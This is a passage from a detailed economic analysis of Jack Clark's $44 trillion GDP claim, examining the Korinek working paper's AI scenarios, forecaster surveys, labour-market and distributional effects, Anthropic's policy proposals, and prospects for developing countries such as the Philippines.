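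A planned change to the model could lower the figure further. In standard theories of saving, people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now and will do so only for a higher return. The current version does not link the return on capital to economic growth in this way. Korinek and colleagues intend to add this link in a future version and write that it could raise the return substantially.

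## Whether the $44 trillion supports the argument

Clark used the $44 trillion to support his claim about science. He told the IMF that economic doctrine suggests "new industries and inventions would need to have been created" for an economy to grow that much, and that AI systems capable of autonomous science would supply them. But almost all of the growth in the model that produced the number comes from other sources.

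### Growth without new inventions

In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas at the start of 2030 is 0.61 percent larger than it would be without AI. By the working paper's equations, this adds a little over half a percent to GDP, or roughly $0.2 trillion of the $10.9 trillion that AI adds in total. If AI had no effect on discovery, GDP would still be just over $44 trillion, so Clark could have quoted the same number.

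This finding, which Korinek and colleagues call surprising, follows from how research is funded in their model. The research budget is a share of GDP that rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent by 2030, with or without AI. So when AI makes the economy a third larger, the budget grows by a third too. A third more research raises the growth rate of ideas by somewhat less than a third, and that rate is low to begin with. Over the final year of the extreme scenario, ideas grow by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent. If research stayed at its new level permanently, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent higher, but that would take decades.

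The model also leaves out new industries. Its economy has a fixed range of tasks, and AI takes over some of them. New tasks for people can replace some of the old ones, but the extreme scenario, which has the most growth, includes none. Adding them would lower that scenario's GDP in 2030, because people would stay in cognitive occupations doing work that capital would otherwise have done.

Clark's doctrine is sound over a longer period. If an economy keeps adding machines without new ideas, each machine adds less than the one before and growth fades, so several decades of growth at 15 percent would need a great many inventions. A four-year jump does not need so many, because it can come from doing existing office work more cheaply and building a lot of capital, which is how the model gets to $44 trillion.

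A more charitable reading treats AI itself as the new invention. In the extreme scenario, the share of work that AI affects rises from 14 to 50 percent, and someone has to develop the systems for this. Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from recursive self-improvement can be thought of as "hard-coded" into the productivity path they assume. The result therefore depends heavily on AI research, but the model assumes that this research succeeds and would give the same $44 trillion if people did all of it. This reading also doesn't support Clark's argument about biology, physics or materials science.

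### What a fuller account of science would add

Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound", because new ideas in their model make workers more productive but do not lead to more automation. They also leave out robotics and any improvement in the work that machines were already doing before 2024.

The extreme scenario also leaves out Clark's billion virtual scientists. They would multiply the number of researchers by a hundred, whereas research input in the scenario rises by only a third. The paper's ideas equation can be used to estimate their effect if they started work in January 2027. If the number of physical experiments stayed the same and thinking were a poor substitute for them, the stock of ideas would be about 4 percent higher by 2030, which would add somewhat more than $1 trillion to GDP. If the virtual scientists had all the laboratories and equipment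 they needed, the stock of ideas would be two and a half times as large and GDP would more than double, so $44 trillion would be far too low.

Clark's claim about science is compatible with any figure in this range, and the working paper doesn't narrow it. Both results are also too high for 2030, because in the model an idea raises productivity throughout the economy as soon as someone has it. In practice, a drug discovered in 2027 would probably still be in trials in 2030.

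The $44 trillion is a fair illustration of what could happen if AI did almost half of all cognitive work at less than half the cost, and if investors paid for the capital this requires. Such an economic boom and a boom in science could each happen without the other. AI could produce large numbers of proofs and candidate drugs until 2030 while GDP followed the modest scenario, or automated office work could make the country much richer while laboratories continued at their old pace.

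Official productivity statistics would not easily show whether growth came from new ideas or from doing existing work more cheaply. Economists often treat TFP growth as a sign of new ideas, as Bloom and colleagues did, but nearly all of the 7.3 percent TFP growth in the last year of the extreme scenario comes from doing existing work more cheaply.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and write that none can yet be ruled out. But they did ask the public about the assumptions, through a survey of 10,980 American adults that the polling company Morning Consult ran in August 2026. The questions covered when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it saved, whether it would work alone, and how long a worker who lost a job to AI would need to find a new occupation.

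The public was split on the point that matters most to Clark, whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery on its own. Thirty-nine percent expected this by 2030, and 40 percent said it would never happen. People agreed more about ordinary work. Three quarters expected AI to handle routine business emails and documents by 2030, and 58 percent expected it to be able to build and maintain a software product.

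The researchers converted each person's survey answers into inputs for the model and used it to calculate GDP, which no respondent had forecast. They could do this for the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030; other respondents were asked about 2027. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent, so fewer than a quarter of respondents gave answers implying a result near the extreme scenario's 32 percent.

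This match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's other inputs, including the supply of capital, were set to that scenario's values for everyone. The result is also probably too low, because the model uses answers about time savings from today's AI to represent productivity in 2030.

The measure of what AI will be able to do probably errs in the other direction. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks, which the researchers converted into 71 percent of cognitive work. But people in cognitive occupations gave a median estimate of 27 percent for the share of their own working time spent on tasks that AI would do as well as they could by 2030. If that figure replaces the 71 percent, AI would affect about 17 percent of all work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may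 know things about their jobs that a list of eight tasks leaves out.

### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in March by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey that asked directly about growth. The survey took place between October 2025 and February 2026 and included economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

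Economists estimated the probability of three levels of AI progress by 2030. On average, they gave 39 percent to the slow level, in which AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. They gave 47 percent to the moderate level, in which AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days. They gave 14 percent to the rapid level, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

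So most of them expected AI to improve a lot but not to change growth much. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow about 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts used for comparison, including the IMF's, were lower, at 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The median economist expected 3.3 percent if AI progressed rapidly.

The table puts the working paper's scenarios on the same scale. The ranges depend on whether one compares whole calendar years or the size of the economy at the start of 2025 and 2030.

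| Forecast or scenario | Average US growth per year, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|
| Eight official and private forecasts | 1.9–2.1% |
| Modest scenario | 2.3% |
| Economists, overall | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% |
| Substantial scenario | 3.3–3.7% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% |
| Extreme scenario | 6.3–7.9% |

The economists thus expected machines that outdo people at most things to lead to roughly the same growth as the substantial scenario, in which AI does only 12 percent of the country's work. Growth in the extreme scenario is about twice as fast.

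These forecasts also allow a rough estimate of how likely economists thought such growth was. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges into a single distribution, which gives a one in ten chance that growth averages more than 6.4 percent if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives 1.4 percent. The true figure would be slightly higher, since growth could also be that fast without rapid progress. Policy researchers and employees of AI companies thought very fast growth was more likely. Their combined distribution gives about a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent a year if progress is rapid.

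The final results include only 121 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted, and only two of the 69 economists were among the well-known ones the team had tried to recruit. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and region, which made little difference.

### Why the economists' forecasts are so low

Timing explains part of the low figure. AI could reach the rapid level of progress as late as the end of 2030, and the growth forecast covers the five years before that. But the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 percent for 2045 to 2049, when such machines would have existed for at least fourteen years.

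The economists most often cited slow adoption in their written explanations. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to measurably affect productivity, and the economists expected the same of AI. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. If AI progress was rapid, the economists expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

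Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than the economists' overall forecast, which is close to the 32 percent gain in the extreme scenario. The economists expected a gain of this size to take about 25 years, rather than the less than four years in the extreme scenario, so their dispute with Clark's figure is mostly about speed.

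The study's economists disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable AI would become. Tom Cunningham, whose work on self-improvement came up earlier, had argued the opposite. Part of the reason for the study's finding is that its descriptions of AI progress cover only what systems can do, so any disagreement about adoption counts as disagreement about economics.

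### Lower and higher estimates

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, because most of the tasks it could affect were of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Over ten years this comes to 0.7 percent, which the modest scenario reaches by 2030. At Acemoglu's rate, AI would take about 180 years to raise TFP by the extreme scenario's 13.4 percent. But he published the estimate in 2024, when AI systems could do much less.

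Most other estimates are in between. Karger and colleagues report that the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a 1.5 percent gain in GDP by 2035. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast about 1.5 points, which Korinek and colleagues consider comparable to their "substantial" scenario.

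Their extreme scenario goes well beyond all of these, so they compare it with work on AI that could do nearly everything people do. In GATE, a model from Epoch AI, investment in computing leads to more automation, and the extra output pays for more computing. Korinek himself has modelled an economy after such AI arrives, in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and gave it about even odds of happening by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour.

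Even odds by 2100 is a much weaker claim than $44 trillion by 2030. An economist can believe that AI will eventually cause explosive growth and still think Clark's date is decades too early. The lowest and highest estimates also rest on different assumptions about how much work AI will do, so they do not contradict each other.

### If the AI forecasts were too low

Most people have recently underestimated AI progress. A week after Clark's lecture, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that readers would have forecast well by assuming that what these leaders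 promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

Forecasters did better on 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions with results on several benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and the best system reached 72.6. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, their forecast was 20 points too low. The larger errors were underestimates, as Todd also found.

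All this is a good reason to doubt the economists' 14 percent, which also predates the mathematical results of summer and autumn 2026. But raising it would still leave their forecasts far from Clark's figure. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median growth forecast would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent a year, which would add about 4 percent to GDP over five years. The estimated chance of growth as fast as in the extreme scenario would rise from 1.4 to about 10 percent. A much higher forecast would require the economists to be wrong about adoption too, and benchmark scores cannot show that.

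One measure in Todd's scoring, revenue, is closer to the economy than the others. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies passed $100 billion in July. The $10 billion difference is about 0.03 percent of American GDP, so a forecast that is badly wrong about the AI industry can still be nearly right about the economy.

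Under the working paper's arithmetic, AI can become much more capable without a matching rise in GDP. Cognitive work makes up 62 percent of all work. If AI could help with all of it by 2030, but people used AI for only 20 percent of it, as in the modest scenario, AI would do about 12 percent of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. GDP would fall far short of $44 trillion, even though the systems would be more capable than the extreme scenario assumes.

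Some benefits would not appear in GDP. Someone who prepares a tax return with AI instead of paying an accountant saves money and may get a better result, but GDP no longer includes the accountant's fee. A proof of a famous conjecture adds nothing to GDP beyond what it cost to produce.

### Weak demand, financial crashes and catastrophe

The model also leaves out several things that could slow growth. Korinek and colleagues list business cycles, financial disruption, politics and catastrophic risks, and say any of them could be important.

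Of the effects the model leaves out, weak demand is the easiest to trace. When people lose their jobs, they spend less, so other companies sell less and lay off workers too. In the model, prices adjust until everything the economy can produce is sold, so this second round of layoffs cannot happen. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario, which in a real economy would probably set off a recession unless governments or investors spent enough to replace the lost spending.

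Investors would have to do most of this spending, since the scenario requires them to put more than half of output into new capital. Their spending would keep factories and builders busy, but only as long as they expected large profits. If a stock market crash lowered those expectations, businesses would immediately lose customers, and the economy would lose the new machines needed for later growth.

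Catastrophes are harder to quantify, and the model does not include the biological weapons or loss of control that Clark warned about in the same lecture. The $44 trillion figure therefore comes from an extreme scenario in which nothing goes badly wrong.

Some of the omitted effects would therefore raise output and others would lower it, and over so short a period the harmful ones probably matter more. A financial crisis can reduce output within months, while the feedback loops between discovery and automation take years to build up, because someone has to turn each discovery into a product and find buyers for it. By 2040 the beneficial effects could easily matter more.

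### What the data for 2027 could show

Korinek and colleagues expect almost all of the difference between their scenarios to appear after 2027, but think it may become clear within a year or two which scenario the economy is following. The next table, calculated for this report from their formulas, shows each scenario at the start of 2028. The growth figures assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, so the extreme scenario's figure is somewhat too high.

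| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 14% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Productivity with AI, compared with no AI | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| GDP growth during 2027 | – | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7% |

The best early evidence would be how often people use AI at work. In the extreme scenario this rises 2.5 times in 18 months, compared with 1.4 times in the modest one. The Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI at all would miss much of this rise. Asking firms how many contracts, invoices or support calls they handled with AI would be far more useful. Repeating the field trials that measured time savings would show whether the productivity gain was also growing.

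GDP data would only help identify the extreme scenario. Growth rates of 2.2 and 3.3 percent are both ordinary for the United States, and a change in interest rates or trade could easily account for the difference. Growth of 6 or 7 percent would be very hard to explain without AI. If growth in 2027 stayed close to the modest scenario's 2.2 percent, the economy would have to grow about 17 percent in each of the next two years to reach $44 trillion on the model's schedule.

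## Workers and countries that would gain or lose

Clark cited the $44 trillion figure in his IMF lecture but left out the same scenario's labour market results. In that scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed at the start of 2030, and American workers earn about as much in total as they would have without AI. Almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The model covers only the United States, and most of the countries represented at the Bangkok meetings own little of that capital.

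### Pay and jobs in the three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues compare wages and incomes in 2030 with the no-AI path. The change in cognitive employment is measured from mid-2026.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
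| Wages in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario because workers get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Their share falls to 45.2 percent while GDP rises by 32.4 percent, so labour income is about 60 percent of what GDP would be without AI (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598). Workers earn more in total in the substantial scenario, although GDP rises only a quarter as much.

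In the model, cognitive workers, who are the majority, lose and other workers gain. Electricians and cooks earn a third more because demand for their work rises as the economy grows, and few people can switch to it quickly. Cognitive wages are about 6 percent lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, whereas without AI, pay grows by 1.67 percent a year. Overall unemployment is higher than the peak annual rate after the 2008 financial crisis, which was just below 10 percent.

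### Why displaced workers stay unemployed

In the model, the growing occupations do not quickly hire laid-off office workers, because changing occupation is hard. A laid-off manager can look for work in both groups of occupations, but in normal times her search outside her own group is only 17 percent as effective as that of someone with experience there. Korinek and colleagues chose this figure to match data from 2010–19, in which about one in seven people who found jobs changed group. The extreme scenario lowers it to 4 percent. The manager is also unlikely to find another cognitive job, because firms with too many cognitive workers do not replace those who quit.

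The paper's equations limit how fast people can switch occupations. An experienced jobseeker has at most a 76 percent chance of finding work in a given month, no matter how many vacancies there are. For a displaced cognitive worker looking outside her group, the limit is 0.04 × 0.76, or about 3 percent a month, which implies an average wait of nearly three years. With the normal 0.17 in place of 0.04, the limit is 13 percent a month and the average wait is about eight months. By 2030, only about a third of the net loss of cognitive jobs shows up as moves into other occupations, and the rest as unemployment.

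The 4 percent is an assumption, since AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure it. Korinek and colleagues note that only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. They also expect switching to be harder when many people attempt it at once. The median respondent in the August survey was less pessimistic and thought a worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation, which implies an effectiveness of 6.4 percent.

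In another respect, the model is too optimistic, because anyone who changes group immediately earns the new group's full wage. In earlier studies, displaced workers who found new jobs typically lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

### How fast pay falls and how much capital there is

Employers could keep more cognitive workers if pay fell quickly, so the speed of pay cuts determines whether the damage comes as lower wages or unemployment. The next table shows the extreme scenario at four speeds of pay cuts. The last column, cognitive workers' total pay, is the product of the paper's figures for wages and employment.

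| Share of the needed pay cut made each year | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment | All unemployment | Total cognitive pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | −43% |
| Half (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% | −31% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% | −28% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% | −27% |

Faster pay cuts save jobs but make cognitive workers poorer as a group. Tasks substitute poorly for each other, so customers do not buy much more office work when it gets cheaper. A union that resisted pay cuts would raise its members' total pay, but more of them would be out of work.

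The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. Automated work needs machines, and if investors supply them slowly, the machines become expensive to rent and their owners keep more of the gain. In a simplified calculation for the substantial scenario, wages would rise by 5.5 percent if the rental rate of capital stayed the same. The rate instead rises by 4.6 percent, and wages by only 1.9 percent.

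In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher than it would be without AI if the supply of capital is unlimited, and 9.7 percent higher in the main version, where the elasticity of capital supply is 3. If the elasticity is 1, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower. An elasticity of 1 is the most realistic of the three for so short a period, because it requires the least new investment. In that case GDP would be 21.3 percent higher than without AI, but the labour share would fall to 41.2 percent. Workers would earn half of what GDP would have been without AI (0.412 × 1.213 = 0.50) instead of 60 percent of it, a loss of one sixth. The AI is the same in all three cases, so whether the average American worker gains depends largely on how fast the country can add capital.

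### What compensation would cost

In the main version of the extreme scenario, the winners gain far more than the losers lose. Suppose GDP without AI would be 100. Labour would get 60, of which cognitive workers, who make up 62.4 percent of employment, would get 37.4. A 31 percent fall in that income would cost them 11.6. AI raises GDP to 132.4, a gain of 32.4, which is almost three times their loss. Making up the loss would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP with AI, or about $3.9 trillion a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. A government could raise the money by taking a little over a third of the increase in capital income.

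The 9 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because it includes the former wages of people who have since found better-paid work in other occupations. If they need no compensation, the cost falls to about 7 percent of GDP. It would be higher if people took a pay cut when they changed occupation, as they usually do.

Korinek and colleagues doubt that such a transfer would happen by itself. Governments have never made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers, the country had the means to compensate the affected regions but mostly did not.

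In a less favourable case, AI produces hardly any surplus to share. Korinek and colleagues combine the productivity gain from the substantial scenario, 57 percent on the work AI does, with the disruption from the extreme scenario, where AI automates 90 percent of that work, no new tasks appear and changing occupation is very hard. They also set the elasticity of capital supply at 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

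The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace many workers but are only slightly cheaper than them. When AI replaces a worker, her whole wage goes to the owner of the machine, however small the saving. In this case capital income rises by 11.5 percent of what GDP would be without AI, which is more than the economy as a whole gains. Compensation for the workers would therefore have to come from people who had profited largely at their expense.

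### Evidence on jobs in late 2026

American data show little of this so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month.

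Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. On these figures, AI had created more construction jobs than companies said it had destroyed elsewhere. The comparison is too favourable to AI because it leaves out jobs that companies quietly left unfilled and includes construction jobs that end when the building is finished.

Young workers are the most likely to suffer when employers leave jobs unfilled. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Other research has found smaller effects or none, and Korinek and colleagues call the effects on the overall labour market "relatively muted".

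One of those colleagues, Anthropic's head of economics Peter McCrory, had written in July that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted this with Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. McCrory was describing the labor market at the time, while Amodei was making a forecast. The extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 11.9 percent falls within Amodei's range.

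American workers' share of income reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter, according to Axios. The official series measures business income differently from the model and was falling long before companies used chatbots, so this figure does not show that the economy is already halfway through the model's fall from 60 percent to 45. Low unemployment does not rule out the extreme scenario either, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

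Clark set gains in research jobs against losses in call centres, according to 财联社, but research employs too few people to make up for losses on the scale of the extreme scenario. Life, physical and social scientists hold about 1 percent of American jobs, so doubling their number would add about 1.5 million jobs, while the extreme scenario adds about 14 million people to the unemployed.

He gave Bhatt a better reason to expect that people will still have work. He said people strongly prefer other people for some jobs, especially in education and health care, and that he would send his children to a human school even if a robot school got better results. Teachers and health professionals make up roughly a fifth of the cognitive workers in the model. If parents and patients insist on human workers and are willing to pay for them, AI may displace fewer of these workers than assumed in the model.

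### Anthropic's policy framework

Four months before the lecture, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for responding to job losses on this scale in its *Economic Policy Framework*. The framework matches its proposals to the severity of the disruption, using the unemployment rate as the main trigger. The month the framework came out, Andersen (2026) reported in *Anthropics AI hotar jobben* that Anthropic was spending the equivalent of €170 million to understand how AI affects work.

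For unemployment of about 5 percent, Anthropic proposes giving every American an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It also proposes paying for training tied to particular employers and topping up the wages of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. American evidence suggests that this wage insurance pays for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, the government would automatically extend unemployment benefits and support people whose benefits had run out.

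Making it easier to enter licensed occupations would most directly address the main cause of unemployment in the model. About 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate. If easier entry doubled the effectiveness of a displaced worker's search from 4 to 8 percent, the limit on her monthly chance of changing occupation would also double, from 3 to 6 percent.

Anthropic acknowledges that the investment accounts would come too late for most people who lose their jobs before 2030. At the extreme scenario's net return of 8.3 percent, the accounts would need about $47 trillion of assets, roughly a quarter of the country's capital, to pay full compensation of $3.9 trillion a year.

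The unemployment trigger could also miss much of the damage. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, yet unemployment stays at 4.6 percent. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust at once, cognitive workers lose 42 percent of their pay and unemployment is only 3.1 percent. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and the labour share as well, but does not say what level of either should lead to action.

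If unemployment reached 10 percent and the disruption was more than the economy could absorb, Anthropic would support rules that slow the displacement of workers. It wants the rules to apply to every company, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Unemployment is 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario that Clark's $44 trillion figure comes from, so his own company might want the government to slow automation in that scenario, and slower automation would reduce the $44 trillion.

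### Rich and poor countries

Compensating the people who lose is harder between countries than within one. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI system, its shareholders and customers gain and the American government can tax the profits, but the Philippine government has to support the workers who lose their jobs.

The IMF's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI will affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide. Thai PBS Policy Watch repeated the figure in *เตือนสึนามิ AI เปลี่ยนโลก กระทบตำแหน่งงาน 40% ทั่วโลก*, whose headline warns of an AI "tsunami". *Gen-AI* divides exposed jobs into those where AI is likely to help the worker and those where it is more likely to replace part of the work. The table also includes the IMF's index of how prepared countries are for AI, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation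 and regulation.

| Countries | Exposed jobs | AI likely to help | Work at risk | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 60% | 27% | 33% | 0.68 |
| Emerging | 40% | 16% | 24% | 0.46 |
| Low-income | 26% | 8% | 18% | 0.32 |

Low-income countries have fewer jobs at risk from AI because more of their people farm or do other manual work, but they also have much less to gain. They have more than two jobs at risk for each one that AI is likely to help, while in advanced countries the two numbers are nearly equal.

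*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, put exposure, preparedness and access to technology into a model of the world economy. In the model, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones, and better preparation in poor countries was unlikely to close the gap completely. If a two-to-one ratio held in the extreme scenario, AI would raise American GDP by 32 percent and a poor country's by 16 percent, making the gap 14 percent wider by 2030. A poor country growing three percentage points faster than the United States would need almost five years to make that up.

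Poor countries would also have to compete with the United States for capital. The extreme scenario requires an extra $71 trillion by 2030, some of it from abroad, and the American return on capital rises by 1.8 percentage points. If a government with debt of 60 percent of GDP eventually had to pay an interest rate that much higher, the extra interest would cost about 1.1 percent of GDP a year.

Job losses are also more serious in countries with young populations. The IMF put the fall in demand for labour from AI at 10 percent, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Rich countries could use AI to make up for labour shortages, but developing Asia needed 150 million new jobs within ten years. If every business needs 10 percent fewer workers for the same output, output has to rise by 11 percent to keep the same number of people employed.

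Clark told the IMF that data centres are concentrated in the United States, China and, increasingly, the Middle East. A 2025 survey by Epoch AI supports him on the first two. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch could identify, and China had about 15 percent. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* found that high-income countries, with 17 percent of the world's people, produced 87 percent of notable AI models and received 91 percent of venture capital for AI. A company in Nairobi can still use a model that runs in Virginia, so this concentration affects who earns money from AI and who could cut off access more than it affects who can use it.

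### The Philippines and the leapfrog claim

Clark argued that developing countries that supply raw materials for AI can "leapfrog" by building scientific testing facilities and staffing them with human and AI scientists. This would develop a scientific community in those countries while making their place in the supply chain more valuable. He told Bhatt this was like countries skipping straight to 5G mobile networks.

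The Philippines is a good test of this idea because it has both raw materials and many exposed jobs. Its outsourcing industry, mostly call centres and office services, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, or 8 percent of GDP. Clark named these jobs when he spoke about losses. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported that automation was starting to replace some of the industry's tasks. A 2025 IMF working paper on the Philippine labour market estimated that about a third of all jobs were highly exposed to AI and about one worker in seven was at risk of displacement.

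If AI eliminated a fifth of the Philippines' outsourcing industry, the country would lose about 360,000 jobs and nearly $8 billion a year in export earnings. The Philippines is the world's second-largest nickel producer, after Indonesia, but all its mineral exports earn only about $7 billion, so they would have to more than double to make up the loss. Also, most nickel goes into stainless steel, and an AI boom would raise demand for it only indirectly.

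Indonesia shows what a country can gain by processing its own minerals. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and its exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. But Chinese companies own most of the refineries, so much of the profit leaves the country. Clark anticipated this problem when he advised governments, "Don't let those companies be sold to other countries." A country that needs foreign money to build its refineries would find that advice difficult to follow.

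The Philippines has a stronger position in electronics. Its factories assemble and test computer chips, and electronics make up more than half of the country's goods exports. The factories could benefit from demand for AI hardware, although foreign companies own many of them and they import most of their parts.

Testing laboratories would be a much bigger change, because the Philippines spends only about 0.3 percent of GDP on research. Countries could skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones because a mobile network needed less infrastructure than copper wires to every house. An automated laboratory, however, needs more infrastructure than an ordinary one, including reliable power, spare parts and engineers who can repair the robots. It also employs few people. If each laboratory had 300 staff, the country would need 1,200 laboratories to replace the 360,000 lost jobs.

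The best precedent for Clark's idea comes from China. WuXi AppTec started in Shanghai in 2000 as a laboratory that did routine chemistry for Western drug companies. It helped train scientists and build an industry, and by the mid-2020s large Western companies were buying the rights to many drugs that Chinese firms had discovered. Contract testing can lead to original research, but the change took more than twenty years, and China had a huge home market, strong universities and thousands of scientists returning from abroad.

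For most poor countries, using AI is a more promising way to leapfrog than building AI laboratories. The World Bank recommends "small AI", cheap tools that run on ordinary phones and help with specific tasks, such as diagnosing a crop disease. Like mobile phones, these tools let people skip a stage of development, because a farmer who has never had an agricultural adviser can use them without waiting for the government to train thousands of advisers.

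## Building capacity while slowing AI development

Clark told his audience in Bangkok that governments should build what AI-driven science needs while the world goes "slowly and deliberately" on developing AI itself. The two proposals are compatible if the first is about using AI and the second is about making it stronger. But the same computer chips serve both purposes, and AI companies help pay for stronger models by selling the ones they have.

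### What Clark asked for

For ten years Clark had told governments to build power supplies and data centres. In Bangkok he added laboratories, large scientific instruments and robots to the list, saying that without them "we will run very quickly out of capacity". He also wanted faster ways of getting discoveries into clinics, factories and fields. He gave no costs and did not say which of these should come first.

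His requests for restraint were just as general. He said AI in biological research needed the strictest human oversight and transparency. He also said companies such as Anthropic would have to decide how closely to supervise AI systems that do AI research, and that governments would probably need rules for this too, because people could otherwise lose control of the technology. According to 财联社, he thought governments had only a few years left to build safeguards. The only specific rule he proposed in Bangkok was the disclosure requirement he described to Bhatt, which he liked partly because regulators could apply it without special expertise.

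His company, Anthropic, had been more specific in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the American government should have the power to block dangerous models, with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. For biology, it recommended screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. None of these measures would delay a drug trial, so caution in biology need not conflict with getting new drugs to patients sooner.

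Human oversight is harder to combine with Clark's billion virtual scientists. If the world's 10 million scientists spent eight hours a day supervising them, each virtual scientist would get less than five minutes of supervision a day. With ten billion virtual scientists, each would get 29 seconds. Even with one billion, if one in a hundred needed a full-time human supervisor, the task would occupy every scientist in the world.

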